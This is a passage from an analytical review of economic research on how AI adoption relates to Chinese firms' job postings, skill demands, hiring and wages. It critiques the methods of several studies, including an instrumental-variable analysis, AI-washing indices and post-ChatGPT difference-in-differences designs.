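3. They estimate how a firm's AI stock varies with its leniency score. This is the first stage. The coefficient is 42.2, so a firm whose examiners have grant rates 10 percentage points higher should have about 4.2 more applications in its stock.
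4. They relate the number of listed skills only to the part of the AI stock that the leniency score predicts. This is the second stage.

An instrument has to predict the cause reasonably well, which researchers usually check with the first-stage F-statistic. By a common rule of thumb it should be at least 10, and Chen, Sun and Yuan report 14.98. Their second-stage estimates are 0.0003 for aligned skills and 0.0004 for non-aligned ones, slightly larger than the ordinary estimates of 0.0002. They conclude that hidden influences such as good management distort the ordinary estimates very little, and that the relationship is causal.

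### What a lenient examiner can change

The researchers add a patent application to a firm's AI stock when the firm files it. An examiner's leniency affects whether the patent office later grants the patent, so it cannot directly increase the stock they measure.

Examiners could affect a firm's AI stock indirectly, since winning one patent may encourage the firm to file more. But Chen, Sun and Yuan match the examiners of a given year's applications with the AI stock in the same year. They count applications because approval can take several years, so few of those decisions would have come in time to affect that year's stock.

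It is also unclear why a patent grant should make a firm more capable in AI, since its engineers know the same things whether the examiner approves or rejects their application. A grant gives the firm legal protection, which might help it raise money, sell more and recruit more people. The firm would then place more job advertisements and list more skills in total, without understanding its jobs any better.

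If leniency cannot directly change the stock, the strong first stage needs another explanation. One possible explanation is how the study treats firms that file no AI applications in a given year. Such a firm has no AI examiners to average, so it has no leniency score. Yet the second stage has 450,538 observations, exactly as many as the ordinary regression. Either every listed firm in the sample filed an AI application every year, which is hardly believable, or the researchers filled in the missing scores without explaining how. If they used zero, the score would mainly separate firm-years with AI applications from those without. It would then predict the AI stock simply because firms that file AI applications have more of them, and that difference is not random.

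The first stage also has 28,428 observations, while the second has 450,538. The smaller figure is probably the number of firm-years, because neither the AI stock nor the leniency score varies between a firm's occupations, and the two figures imply a plausible average of 16 occupations per firm-year. Both stages should use the same observations, but here a company that advertises for a hundred occupations counts once in the first stage and a hundred times in the second. The F-statistic of 14.98 therefore does not describe the instrument's strength in the regression that produced the results.

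The second-stage estimates also look too precise. Instrumental-variable estimation uses only the variation that the instrument predicts, so its standard errors are normally much larger than those from an ordinary regression. Roughly, an F-statistic of 15 with 28,428 observations means that the instrument explains about 0.05% of the remaining variation in the AI stock, which should make the standard errors around 40 times larger. The reported standard errors are 0.0001 and 0.0002, compared with 0.0001 in the ordinary regressions. Rounding hides some of the difference, and the rough calculation assumes better-behaved data than patent counts, but these probably cannot explain so large a gap.

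Chen, Sun and Yuan say that the assignment of patent examiners is close to random among applications in the same technology class and period, but their regressions control for the year and not for the technology class. If examiners of speech recognition patents grant more applications than examiners of industrial robots, a manufacturer that moves from robots into speech recognition would get more lenient examiners. It would also start to advertise for different people, even if the patent grants had no effect on its hiring.

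Chen, Sun and Yuan report that examiner leniency did not predict a firm's size or its number of non-AI patents, and was unrelated to the firm's observable characteristics at the time of application. It did predict the number of listed skills. They do not publish these results but offer them on request. They do not mention checking whether leniency predicts the number of postings, which would be the most useful check. They accept that nobody can test directly whether leniency affects skills only through AI, and that the estimates apply only to firms whose AI patenting depends on their examiners.

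Some of these problems may come from poor reporting rather than the calculations. A stock of granted patents, for example, would fit the instrument much better than the stock of applications that the researchers describe. As published, though, the instrument does not support the conclusion that AI capability causes firms to list more skills.

### Clearer wording

Chen, Sun and Yuan suggest two ways AI could affect job postings. One is that AI helps a firm process information about its own jobs, so it can describe them more clearly. They test this by examining how consistent and vague the postings are.

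The study defines consistency as the average cosine similarity between all pairs of postings in a group. A bank whose 2021 advertisements for accountants closely resemble each other gets a high score. The study measures vagueness using a list of expressions such as "familiar with", "some knowledge of" and "experience preferred", counting how often they appear and calculating the share of skill sentences that contain at least one. Firms with more AI patents had more consistent postings and fewer vague expressions.

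The fall in vague expressions is a point in the researchers' favour. If a firm had only placed more advertisements, a simple count of these expressions would have risen along with everything else. (The published significance levels are too generous, however. Both vagueness results are significant at the 5% level, not the 1% level that the table indicates.)

But some expressions on the list are fairly precise. "Experience preferred" means that people without experience can apply. "Familiar with Python" is a lower requirement than "expert in Python", so a firm that replaces the first with the second has raised its requirements. Firms that file more AI patents may well be recruiting more specialists, so part of the apparent gain in clarity could reflect demand for greater expertise.

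Consistency has a similar weakness, since a company can make its postings alike by giving every branch the same template, whether or not the template is any good. The measure is also undefined for a group with only one posting, which has no pairs to compare, yet the regression again has 450,538 observations. If the researchers gave such groups a score of zero, firms would seem to become more consistent just by advertising more often.

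### Earlier demand for new skills

The other suggested mechanism is anticipation. Chen, Sun and Yuan argue that AI helps firms notice new skill needs before the official standards include them, perhaps by analysing which skills predict good performance or by following what competitors do. They test this with forward-looking skills, which are those new to an occupation in the 2022 standards. The number of such skills in each group, their share of all non-aligned skills, and their average number per posting all rise with the AI stock.

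The share and the average per posting are the study's best evidence against the objection about advertising volume, because placing more copies of the same advertisement would not change either of them. If these two results are right, firms with more AI patents do ask for a different mix of skills.

The claim that firms were ahead of the standards is harder to support, because the researchers compare only the first and last versions of O*NET and skip the releases in between. If O*NET added a task in 2019, the study would class the related skill as forward-looking, and a firm that asked for it in 2021 would count as having anticipated a standard that was already two years old. Postings from late 2022 could even come after the final version. A stronger test would date each new task and use only postings from before that date.

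The larger difficulty is that the published coefficients cannot all be in the same units. In the main regression, β is the change for one additional application, which is why the researchers multiply it by 150. The tables for the two mechanisms have the same label, "AI_stock", but the same multiplication gives some impossible results:

| Outcome | Published coefficient | Coefficient × 150 | If the unit is one application |
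|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of postings | 0.0801 | 12.0 | Impossible, as the maximum is 1 |
| Vague expressions, number | −0.0058 | −0.9 | Possible |
| Vague expressions, share of skill sentences | −0.0025 | −0.38 | Possible, but a fall of 38 percentage points |
| Forward-looking skills, number | 0.0080 | 1.2 | Possible |
| Forward-looking skills, share of non-aligned skills | 0.0085 | 1.3 | Impossible, as the maximum is 1 |
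| Forward-looking skills, average per posting | 0.0085 | 1.3 | Possible, but too large to fit the main result |

The last row conflicts with the main result because all forward-looking skills are non-aligned. Non-aligned skills rise by only about 3%, or roughly 0.3 in a typical posting with 10 of them, so the forward-looking ones can hardly rise by 1.3.

This is probably because the researchers measured the AI stock in standard deviations for some of these regressions. They interpret the consistency result that way, as a rise of 8 percentage points for one standard deviation. But they treat the coefficient for the number of forward-looking skills as unstandardized, multiplying 0.0080 by 150 to get 1.2 more skills per group for one standard deviation. If that coefficient were in standard deviations too, the increase would be 0.008 skills per group, which is almost nothing. In the same units,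 the average per posting would rise by one forward-looking skill in about 120 advertisements.

The three regressions for forward-looking skills also explain the same proportion of the variation, 0.766, although their outcomes are a count, a share and an average per posting, which should behave quite differently. This looks like a copying error. The evidence on anticipation is therefore hard to use until somebody checks the calculations, even though it includes the measures least affected by advertising volume.

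### Experiments with AI-written postings

Chen, Sun and Yuan argue that AI makes job postings more informative, but an experiment on an online labour market found the opposite. Wiles and Horton (2025), in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, offered AI-written first drafts to randomly selected employers who were about to post their first job. *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024), an earlier draft of the same research, describes the design in detail. The experiment ran in June and July 2023 and included 181,962 employers, of whom about 50,000 posted a job. An employer described the job in a sentence or two, and a language model turned this into a full advertisement with a list of skills. About three quarters of the employers accepted the offer, and most of them changed little or nothing in the draft.

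Employers with access to the tool were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing. Their posts also attracted slightly more applications. But the number of people hired did not rise, and each post was 15% less likely to lead to a hire, according to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*. One reason is that easier writing encouraged employers with little intention of hiring to post jobs. Another is that the drafts were vaguer. Where an employer might have asked for a programmer with at least four years' experience who knew Python and Julia, the tool's draft might call for an experienced go-getter with a background in software engineering.

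Without AI, employers who spent more time on an advertisement wrote a longer one, so applicants could treat length as a sign of a serious employer. The AI drafts were all about the same length, so applicants could no longer do this. Wiles and Horton estimate that the time jobseekers lost per posting was worth six times as much as the time employers saved.

In their data, the average number of skills per posting stayed almost exactly the same, at about 4.8, while the text became more generic. The number rose a little for design and software jobs and fell for writing and administrative ones. The main outcome in the Chinese study by Chen, Sun and Yuan is a count of skills, which would not have shown this loss of information, because a list of "research skills", "attention to detail" and "time management skills" counts for as much as three specific skills.

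Wiles and Horton measured the similarity between postings, as Chen, Sun and Yuan did. Each posting's average similarity to all the others rose from 0.753 to 0.767 with the AI tool. This is a modest change, though it covers about a tenth of the distance between the most unusual posting and the most typical one. Wiles and Horton took greater similarity to mean that the postings were more generic, while Chen, Sun and Yuan took it to mean that firms understood their jobs better. Both could be right, because Wiles and Horton compared postings by different employers, while the Chinese study compared postings by the same firm for the same occupation. But similarity alone does not show whether a posting's wording is useful to applicants or just standard phrasing.

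### AI-written applications

The evidence on applicants is similar but more mixed. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) is an observational study of 2.7 million applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short projects. It compares applications from before and after the release of ChatGPT, using a language model to score from 0 to 18 how closely each application addressed the particular job.

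Before ChatGPT, a well-tailored application predicted that the applicant would do the job well. Raising the tailoring score by one standard deviation improved an applicant's chances as much as lowering the price by $26. Better-tailored applications had usually taken more time to write, and applicants who spent more time were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. From March 2024, the same increase in the score helped as much as a price cut of about $15, and the score no longer predicted who would do the job well. Time spent still predicted this, but employers could not see it. Among applications written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer were less well tailored.

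Chen, Sun and Yuan cite Galdin and Silbert as showing that AI made applications more generic. But Galdin and Silbert found that applications became better tailored on average, and that the applications' scores varied more than before. Employers could still tell applications apart, but the differences no longer revealed much about the applicant.

The paper's most striking figures come from a simulation, and no one has observed hiring shifts that large. If written applications carried no information, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

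*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) has stronger evidence about the effect of the tool itself. Freelancer.com offered the tool only to members on certain plans, so the paper uses a difference-in-differences design to compare workers with and without access. Access made cover letters more tailored, especially for workers who had tailored theirs least before. Across the market, the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%, and employers gave more weight to workers' past records on the site. The paper finds no change in total hiring or wages during the first five months. This does not contradict the simulation, because employers could have hired the same number of people but chosen different ones.

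However, help with writing does not always make applications less informative. In *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires*, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025) randomly assigned access to a tool that improved the writing in résumés, in an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers. The tool did not use generative AI. Jobseekers with access were 8% more likely to find work, and employers were no less satisfied with them, so poor writing may have kept employers from recognizing good workers. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* offers a way to reconcile such results. Employers learn more from applications when AI most improves those of the candidates with the most expertise, and less when it mainly helps weak candidates sound like strong ones.

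### Understanding a job and describing it cheaply

Chen, Sun and Yuan attribute the difference from these studies to how people use AI. A writing tool makes text easier to produce without giving the writer anything new to say. AI can also help a firm learn about its own work, and they argue that the firms in their data use it this way. For example, a hospital group might analyse its records and find that its best ward managers are the ones who can read staffing data. If it then adds that skill to its advertisements, applicants learn something true about the job. A drafting tool given only the words "an experienced ward manager" could produce a longer advertisement, but the added details would be guesses.

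This distinction is sensible, and the experiment by Wiles and Horton fits it well. Their tool had to expand a sentence or two into about a hundred words, and it unsurprisingly filled the space with standard phrases. Employers who had thought hard about the job could have added the details, but most did not. The timing also fits, because the Chinese postings end in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, so very few firms in the sample could have used a modern language model to write them.

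The study does not show that the listed firms used AI to analyse their jobs. Patents do not show what software a personnel department uses, so the suggested mechanism may be absent from many of the firms that produce the result. It would help to compare firms whose AI patents cover text analysis or staff management with firms whose patents cover cameras or machinery, because only the first group has an obvious way to use its inventions to write better job advertisements.

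Chen, Sun and Yuan also acknowledge that they lack data on what happened after firms advertised. A more informative posting should bring fewer unsuitable applicants and better matches. Wiles and Horton could follow each posting through to a hire, and found that the AI drafts did worse. For China, Caixin Global (2025) reports research in which more specific postings reduced irrelevant applications, but nobody can check from the listed-firm data whether the listed firms' postings did the same. Chen, Sun and Yuan leave open whether language models will make job advertisements better or worse. A listed firm with a large AI research department can now use the same kind of drafting tool as a first-time employer, and its recruiters may be just as ready to accept the first draft.

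## Listed firms' hiring of AI specialists

A firm that adopts AI may recruit AI specialists whether or not it changes the skills it seeks in other workers. Sun and Lin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Focus, Labor Skill Structure, and Employment Demand*, found that A-share companies advertise more AI jobs, and more kinds of AI job, when they give AI more attention in their annual reports. This finding is hard to interpret because a company may write about AI when it uses it, plans to use it, or wants investors to think it does.

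### From annual reports to AI vacancies

Sun and Lin followed A-share companies from 2007 to 2023. They measured each company's "AI focus" from the text of its annual reports and matched it to job postings on the major recruitment platforms. Chen, Sun and Yuan used patents to represent a firm's command of AI, whereas Sun and Lin wanted to capture an earlier stage, when managers are thinking about the technology but may not have adopted it.

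The response was stronger in smaller companies, companies outside manufacturing, companies that had been employing an inefficient number of workers, and companies with a larger share of high-skilled staff. Sun and Lin attribute the last result to a better fit with the technology. The English abstract also lists regions with advanced AI, but the Chinese abstract lists companies with advanced AI instead.

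Companies relied more on hiring from outside than on training their own staff, and Sun and Lin suggest that attention to AI may crowd out spending on retraining. Hiring specialists from outside is not very surprising, since a bank cannot easily retrain a cashier as a speech-recognition engineer. It would matter more if firms also failed to teach ordinary staff to use AI tools, but a count of AI vacancies cannot show whether they did.

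Sun and Lin also report on degree and experience requirements, which Chen, Sun and Yuan removed from their data. As firms pay more attention to AI, their AI postings concentrate on bachelor's degrees and ask for more experience. Fang, Lin and Liu (2026), in *AI and Labor Market Outcomes*, report that roughly 80% of Chinese AI postings require at least a bachelor's degree and that a growing share require a master's. These findings are compatible if the firms now turning to AI mostly want people to apply it, while research teams elsewhere raise their standards. The rise in required experience may start from a low level, because CSET found that most AI-related postings sought junior people.

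Minimum, average and maximum advertised pay rose about equally. Sun and Lin see signs of both polarization and "inclusive upgrading" in these changes, but an even rise in pay is evidence only of upgrading.

### What the words in an annual report measure

In *The Spillover Effects of Peer AI Rinsing on Corporate Green Innovation*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) look for statements about AI in the section of annual reports where managers discuss the business. They extract every sentence containing a term from a list, which includes "machine learning" and "computer vision" but also looser terms such as "algorithms", "smart manufacturing" and "industrial internet". A language model then discards sentences that are not about AI and classifies the rest as substantive or descriptive. Substantive sentences contain something a reader could check, such as AI product revenue of 50 million yuan, while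 descriptive ones state a plan or an ambition, such as becoming a leading AI company. In a separate test, the model classified over 85% of the sentences correctly.

Li and colleagues treat descriptive sentences as a sign of AI washing, in which a firm exaggerates its AI. A researcher studying managers' attention could instead treat them as a sign of strategy. A firm that plans to build AI tools next year has few results to report this year, so even an honest report would look like AI washing.

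Their index has another weakness:

$$\text{AI washing}=\ln\left(1+\frac{\text{descriptive sentences}}{\text{all AI sentences}}\times\text{all AI sentences}\right)$$

The two totals cancel, so the score is the number of descriptive, or vague, sentences. A company with 20 vague sentences and 200 concrete ones gets the same score as one with 20 vague sentences and no concrete ones.

Other researchers treat annual reports as evidence that firms use AI. Peng (2024), in *人工智能应用与企业就业吸纳* ("AI application and firms' employment"), finds that listed firms employ more people as they apply more AI, while competitors that do not apply it employ fewer. Liu and Yuan (2026), in *人工智能、技能剥离与企业收入差距* ("AI, skill separation and income gaps within firms"), combine report text with job postings and find that applying AI raises ordinary employees' pay more than managers'. If what the reports say about AI mostly reflects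 plans or publicity, both results describe firms that talk about AI, which may differ from other firms in many ways.

Several studies suggest that listed firms' interest in AI is partly about publicity. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing*, compared how much A-share firms wrote about AI with how much their AI patents would predict, and treated the excess as AI washing, or exaggeration. Firms with a larger excess were more likely to receive government innovation subsidies and to get into trouble with regulators later. The subsidies are weak evidence of deception, because a firm that buys good AI systems would also write about AI without having patents for it, and may deserve its subsidy. The later violations are stronger evidence, though firms break rules for many reasons unrelated to AI.

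Exaggerating claims about AI also seems to have helped firms borrow at lower rates. Xu and colleagues found that firms that did so used to have lower borrowing costs than others, but most of this advantage disappeared after the government made AI a national priority in its 2021 five-year plan. Their borrowing costs rose by 0.13 to 0.19 percentage points relative to other firms. Xu and colleagues think the plan led lenders to check AI claims more carefully.

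Wen and Guo's index of exaggeration did not predict later investment in AI. They found a wider gap between words and investment among firms that had difficulty raising money. They also cite a study of digital transformation announcements in which about 30% of A-share firms had to some degree written what investors wanted to hear. Huang and Wang (2026), in *How Does AI-Washing Inhibit Corporate Innovation?*, report that AI-washing reduces the quantity and quality of a firm's innovation. But they build their measure of AI-washing partly from AI patents. If they also measure innovation by patents, some of the relationship results from using patents in both measures.

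Sun and Lin found that firms that write more about AI also advertise for AI staff, but this may not resolve these doubts. The US evidence is mixed. Cao, Liu and colleagues, in *Determinants and Information Content of Voluntary Artificial Intelligence Disclosure*, found that AI disclosure in annual reports is closely related to AI job postings, while Li found that talk about AI in earnings calls did not predict later AI staff. One difference is that Cao and colleagues counted advertisements, whereas Li counted employees. An advertisement for an AI engineer costs little and makes a company look advanced, so reports and postings could agree even if the firm hired nobody. Hiring could also lead to disclosure, because a company that has just built an AI team can write about it in its next report. Checking whether Sun and Lin's firms filled the jobs would help to separate these explanations.

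### Digital transformation and the mix of jobs

Cheng (2025), in *Digital Transformation and the Restructuring of Employment*, also uses words in annual reports, through an index from CSMAR, the database of company accounts. The index is based on how often and how prominently a firm mentions digital technologies. It cannot separate AI from ordinary software, so a supermarket chain that moved its stock records online could score well without any AI. In the abstract, Cheng nonetheless presents the findings as showing how technologies such as large language models are reshaping skill demand.

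Cheng used a language model to sort listed firms' job titles from 2016 to 2023 into five groups, then related each group's share of a firm's postings to the index. A one-point rise in the index, about one standard deviation, goes with a rise of 1.9 percentage points in the professional share and 0.4 points in the technical share. The manual share, which averages 37%, falls by 1.9 points and the clerical support share by 0.5, while the management share barely changes. In a typical firm with 100 vacancies, about two would move from manual to professional work.

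The introduction describes regressions with firm fixed effects, but the main regressions have fixed effects only for industry, province and year. They control for firm characteristics such as size and profitability but still largely compare different companies. A manufacturer of sophisticated machinery has probably always employed more engineers, and written more about digital technology, than a manufacturer of simple parts in the same industry. The results therefore do not show that companies changed their recruitment as they became more digital.

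The division between professional and technical jobs is also unreliable. Cheng's instructions to the language model give programmers and developers as examples of technical jobs, but the table that defines the groups lists software engineers as professionals. Combining the two groups is safer and gives a rise of 2.3 points.

Cheng also reports that demand for abstract tasks rises while demand for routine and manual tasks falls. The scores used to measure this demand multiply the number of postings in each occupational group by a fixed weight, so they would not change if accountants' work became less routine but firms advertised for the same number of accountants.

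### AI hiring and local wages

Recruitment of AI specialists could also affect people who never apply for those jobs. Fang, Lin and Liu studied this using 1.6 million AI job postings from 2016 to 2024, by employers of all kinds. They identified the postings with 73 keywords and removed duplicates. For each city and year, they counted the postings, the firms that placed them and the distinct job titles. They matched these counts to wages in the China Family Panel Studies, a national survey, for 2016, 2018, 2020 and 2022. The sample has 6,905 observations of wage earners aged 18 to 60 outside agriculture.

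Their abstract summarises the result as a wage gain of 0.2–0.3% per unit of AI demand, where a unit is 1,000 postings, firms or job titles. For women it gives 0.5–0.7%. The detailed estimates vary more:

| Measure of AI demand in a city | Average in the sample | Wage gain per extra 1,000, all workers (%) | Wage gain per extra 1,000, women (%) | Wage gain per standard deviation, all workers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
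| AI postings | 4,138 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 2.4 |
| Firms posting AI jobs | 919 | 1.24 | 3.12 | 2.9 |
| AI job titles | 2,642 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 2.5 |

The gain per 1,000 firms looks much larger than the gain per 1,000 postings because 1,000 more firms would more than double the average number of firms, while 1,000 more postings would raise the average number of postings by about a quarter. Measured in standard deviations, the three results are similar. For a worker earning the average wage of 48,398 yuan, 1,000 more AI postings are associated with about 92 yuan more a year. The estimates for men are close to zero and not statistically significant.

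Every worker in a city gets the same AI-demand score, so a nurse in Hangzhou has the same score as a machine-learning engineer there. The estimates therefore describe how wages change in cities where AI recruitment grows, not how AI affects the people who work with it. Fang and colleagues use city and year fixed effects and separate trends for each province. But a city that attracts new industry may still gain AI vacancies and higher wages at the same time. Well-paid workers may also move in, which would raise the average wage even if nobody got a pay rise. Using the previous year's AI demand gave similar but less precise results. Fang and colleagues conclude that their estimates are associations rather than strictly causal effects.

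Women's gains were concentrated in clerical, service and production jobs. Fang and colleagues suggest that AI complements the personal contact and coordination in such work. A simpler possibility is that well-paid engineers spend money locally, so employers in shops and clinics have to pay more to keep their staff. This would raise wages even if AI changed none of the tasks.

Gains were largest in western provinces, but Fang and colleagues found reliable gains only in the main AI clusters. These include the western cities of Chengdu and Chongqing, which may account for much of the western result. Outside the clusters, the estimated gain per 1,000 postings was larger (2.1% compared with 0.42%) but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A thousand extra AI postings would be an enormous change for a small city, so the data provide little evidence about what would happen there.

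### Why the headline counts disagree

Published estimates of the share of Chinese job openings that involve AI differ by a factor of four or more. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) found that 6.4% of mainland job postings in 2025 listed AI skills. The recruitment platform Maimai put AI roles at 26.23% of "new economy" openings in January and February 2026, according to China Daily's *Spring recruitment season highlights surging demand for talent in AI roles* (2026). The share can be higher at individual companies. Luo (2025), in *大厂各显神通 AI人才争夺战打响* ("Big tech firms begin the battle for AI talent"), reports that 87% of the summer internships Baidu offered in 2025 were related to AI.

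| Count | What counts as AI | Share of what | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | Any AI skill, including basic AI literacy | All mainland postings in its data, 2025 | 6.4 |
| PwC, developers only | Advanced AI skills | All mainland postings in its data, 2025 | About 3 |
| PwC, technology sector | Any AI skill | Technology, media and telecoms postings, 2025 | 10.7 |
| Maimai, in China Daily | AI-related roles | New-economy openings, January–February 2026 | 26.2 |
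| Baidu, in Luo | AI-related internships | Baidu's own summer internships, 2025 | 87 |

Much of the gap arises because the two figures are shares of different totals. Maimai's covers only the "new economy", industries driven by technologies such as the internet, where AI jobs are common, while PwC's covers every sector. PwC's figure for technology, media and telecoms is a closer comparison, but at 10.7% it is still well below Maimai's.

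PwC counted 494,000 AI postings, so its 6.4% share implies a total of only about 7.7 million postings. Chen, Fang and colleagues collected 287 million for the same year, although they counted every repeated copy. PwC warns that its data overrepresent formal sectors such as finance and technology, so 6.4% is probably too high for the economy as a whole.

The number of AI jobs also depends on how they are defined. PwC separates "AI users", who need AI literacy or applied skills, from "AI developers", who need advanced skills. Its growth figures imply about 267,000 postings for users and 227,000 for developers in 2025. Only the developers resemble what most people think of as AI specialists, and they make up about 3% of the postings in PwC's data.

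The sources differ on whether AI recruitment has grown. PwC's AI postings fell from 768,000 in 2021 to 494,000 in 2025, but their share rose because total postings in its data fell faster. Fang and colleagues place the peak earlier, in 2018–2019. On the platform Boss Zhipin, average monthly AI postings grew by 8.5% in 2023, 36.5% in 2024 and 74.1% in 2025, according to Caixin's *China's AI Hiring Boom Belies a Struggling Job Market* (2026). These rates imply that AI postings in 2025 were 2.6 times their 2022 level.

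On another platform, Zhaopin, postings in the AI sector grew only 3% over the first three quarters of 2025, according to Caixin's *Beware AI's 'Dumbbell Effect' on Jobs* (2025). A count by sector would leave out an AI engineer at a bank and might include a receptionist at an AI company.

Maimai's increase is the least likely to reflect a change in the work itself. The AI share of its new-economy openings rose in a year from 2.29%, far below PwC's figure for technology in 2025, to 26.23%. China Daily reports that the number of AI postings rose about twelvefold over the same period. If both figures are right, total openings grew by only about 5%, and openings not labelled as AI fell by about a fifth. Some employers may have replaced other vacancies with AI ones, but many probably kept the same job and added "AI" to its title or description.

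## Chinese hiring after the release of ChatGPT

Some Chinese studies rely on the release date of ChatGPT instead of measuring each firm's use of AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and few employers had planned for it. If generative AI changes recruitment, job advertisements for translators should have changed more after that date than those for bricklayers.

Two national studies of this kind find that advertised pay rose in the occupations most exposed to AI, but they differ on whether employers wanted fewer people. Both face the difficulty that China began to abandon its zero-Covid policy a week after ChatGPT's release.

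### Comparing more and less exposed occupations

A simple difference-in-differences design compares two groups, but most occupations are neither fully exposed to AI nor untouched by it. Researchers therefore give each occupation an exposure score and estimate:

$$Y_{ot}=a_o+c_t+\beta\,(E_o\times\text{Post}_t)+u_{ot}$$

Here *Y* is the outcome for occupation *o* in period *t*, such as the years of education that employers ask for. *E* is the exposure score, and Post is 0 before the release and 1 after it. The terms *a* and *c* are fixed effects for occupations and periods, and *u* is the error term. The coefficient β is the extra change that goes with one more unit of exposure. An invented example shows how it works:

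| Occupation | Exposure | Years of education, before | Years of education, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse keeper | 0.2 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 0.4 |
| Accountant | 0.5 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 0.7 |
| Translator | 0.8 | 15.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 |

Each extra 0.3 of exposure goes with an extra 0.3 years, so β is 1. The figure for an occupation with no exposure would have risen by 0.2 years, and the model counts that part of every rise as an effect of the period. The method therefore measures only the change in exposed occupations relative to others. If ChatGPT had led every employer to cut recruitment by a tenth, the whole cut would appear in *c* and β would be zero.

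The exposure scores usually come from the United States, so they describe American jobs. *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？* ("How does progress in AI affect inequality?"), a review by Li and Wang (2026), describes an alternative by Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, and her co-authors. Zhang's team matched the text of about 1.25 million job advertisements from the platform Zhaopin to 2,087 work activities in O*NET. An AI model then rated how far a language model could take over each activity. The scores correlate highly, but not perfectly, with a leading American index.

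Scores built from job advertisements can change as employers respond to AI. *Large language models affecting jobs* (Li Shangyi, 2025) cites a report by Peking University and Zhaopin in which the score for editing and translation rose by 0.09 in two years, to 0.89 in 2024. A researcher studying AI's effect on an occupation should therefore use a score from before ChatGPT's release.

### Listed firms

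Liao, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *The Impact of Large Language Models on Labor Demand*, used over 550,000 Zhaopin postings by listed firms from January 2022 to March 2024. They compared each job description with the tasks in China's 2022 occupational dictionary, assigned it to the most similar occupation, and dropped weak matches. They then gave each Chinese occupation the exposure score of the most similar American one. They split the data into before and after periods at the end of the first quarter of 2023, when they say Chinese language models first reached firms, rather than at ChatGPT's release.

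After ChatGPT's release, advertised pay rose by about 330 yuan a month (3.8%) more in occupations that were one standard deviation more exposed to AI. Employers' requirements in these occupations also rose more, by about 0.3 years of education and 0.1 years of experience.

The lowest education requirement in the data is zero years, which probably means that the researchers counted "no requirement" as zero. An employer who starts asking for a high-school diploma would then add 12 years at once, and such a change in just one posting in forty would produce the whole rise of 0.3 years. The estimated rise also shrinks by about two thirds when the researchers analyse each firm's occupations separately and control for changes in each firm from year to year. Part of the original rise may therefore come from a change in which firms were advertising.

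Liao and colleagues also counted words for different abilities. In exposed occupations, employers asked more often for agreeableness and for what the researchers call intellectual skills, meaning the use of concepts to solve particular problems. Demand for extraversion fell. Their explanation is that jobs became more complex, and that employers cannot tell in advance who will work well with a language model, so they use degrees and experience as signals.

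Another possibility is that firms stopped advertising junior posts. Suppose a publisher usually advertises for a junior translator at 6,000 yuan with no experience and a senior one at 12,000 yuan with five years. If it drops the junior vacancy, its average advertised pay rises from 9,000 to 12,000 yuan and its average experience requirement doubles, even though the senior advertisement has not changed. In occupation averages, this looks the same as a real increase in standards.

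### What happened to the number of jobs

Liao and colleagues measure each occupation's share of all job postings, so their regression cannot support their conclusion that language models had no significant short-run effect on total hiring. Shares add up to 100% whether firms recruit a million people or half a million. The regression shows only that exposed occupations did not clearly gain or lose share, and the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for one standard deviation of exposure runs from a loss of about 5% of the average occupation's share to a gain of about 23%.

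Liao and colleagues found a clearer change after using ChatGPT and similar tools to rate how much AI could assist with each occupation's tasks. They called the top half of occupations complementary and the bottom half substitutable. Among complementary occupations, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a gain in share equal to roughly 30% of the average occupation's share. Among substitutable occupations, exposure made no clear difference. They present this as growth in complementary occupations, but each regression compares occupations only with others in the same half. The more exposed complementary occupations could have gained at the expense of the less exposed ones, leaving the group's total share unchanged.

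The review *AI and jobs* describes another study of a large Chinese platform that also found a shift towards jobs needing skills that complement ChatGPT, such as creativity, problem solving, and research and development. That study used a regression discontinuity, which tests for a jump at the moment of the release. This design works well when nothing else happens around that moment, but other things were happening in China in December 2022.

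Firms with more resources raised their hiring standards more, though not on every measure. Liao and colleagues split the listed firms at their industry's median. For one standard deviation of exposure, advertised pay rose by about 3.9% in larger firms and 2.2% in smaller ones. Larger firms also raised their experience requirements somewhat more, but the difference in education requirements was not significant. More profitable firms raised experience requirements more, and firms with stronger cash flow raised education requirements more. Even the smaller firms are listed companies, so the gap is weak evidence about ordinary small businesses.

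### A smaller sample with a different answer

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Structural Differentiation of Enterprise Labor Demand*, He and Li (2026) found that employers did cut their demand for exposed occupations. They also used Zhaopin, but drew a random sample from employers of all kinds in 2022 and 2023, with 7,339 advertisements left after cleaning. They measured demand as the logarithm of the number of openings in each advertisement and treated December 2022 onward as the period after ChatGPT's release.

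After ChatGPT's release, each additional unit of AI exposure was associated with a fall of about 12% in the number of people sought per job advertisement. A unit is about two thirds of the difference in exposure between the average routine manual job and the average routine cognitive job. The fall was about 18% among routine occupations and 6% among nonroutine ones. Manual jobs showed no clear change. The largest falls were in routine cognitive work, such as basic customer service, and in nonroutine jobs that mostly involve analysing information, such as industry research.

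He and Li found no fall in jobs based on personal contact and complex decisions, and they regard such jobs as more resilient. But that estimate is based on 625 advertisements, and its confidence interval includes a fall about as large as the one for information analysts.

The reduction was concentrated in jobs that asked for less than a year's experience. For these jobs in routine occupations, one unit of exposure was associated with about 22% fewer people per advertisement. There was no reduction in routine jobs that asked for more experience. Private firms cut routine jobs, while state-owned firms did not. He and Li suggest that private firms adjust faster because they are under more pressure to save money.

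These results depend on a small number of advertisements from before ChatGPT's release. Only about 1,400, or 19% of the total, date from the eleven months before December 2022. That is about 127 a month, compared with about 457 a month afterwards. With so few early advertisements, the test for different trends before the release could easily miss a difference.

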